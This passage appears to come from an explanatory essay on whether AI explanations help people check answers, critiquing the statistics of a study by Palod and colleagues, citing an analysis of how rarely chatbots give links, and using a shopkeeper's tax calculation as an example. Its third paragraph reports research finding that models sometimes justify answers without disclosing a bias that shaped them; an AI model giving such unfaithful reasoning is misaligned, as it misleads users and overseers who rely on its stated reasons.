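Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not show this clearly. The gap between the two columns is 21 points for both the two-sided explanations and the full trace, compared with 6 points with nothing added. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so even that 15-point improvement has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. The shorter summary had a gap of 15 points, too close to the full trace's 21 to show that either length is better.

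Outside experiments, readers rarely get links to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. About 32% of the chatbots' messages appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of the exchanges. These rates do not show how length affects checking, because length was only a control variable in the analysis.

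A reader without links can still check the claims in the explanation itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justify answers without disclosing a bias that shaped them, and concluded that visible reasoning is often more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. If the shopkeeper looks up her state's tax rate and it is not 6%, she has good reason to reject the $1,240. Even if the rate is correct, the model may have applied it to the wrong sales total, and a one-line explanation that gives only the rate would not reveal this.
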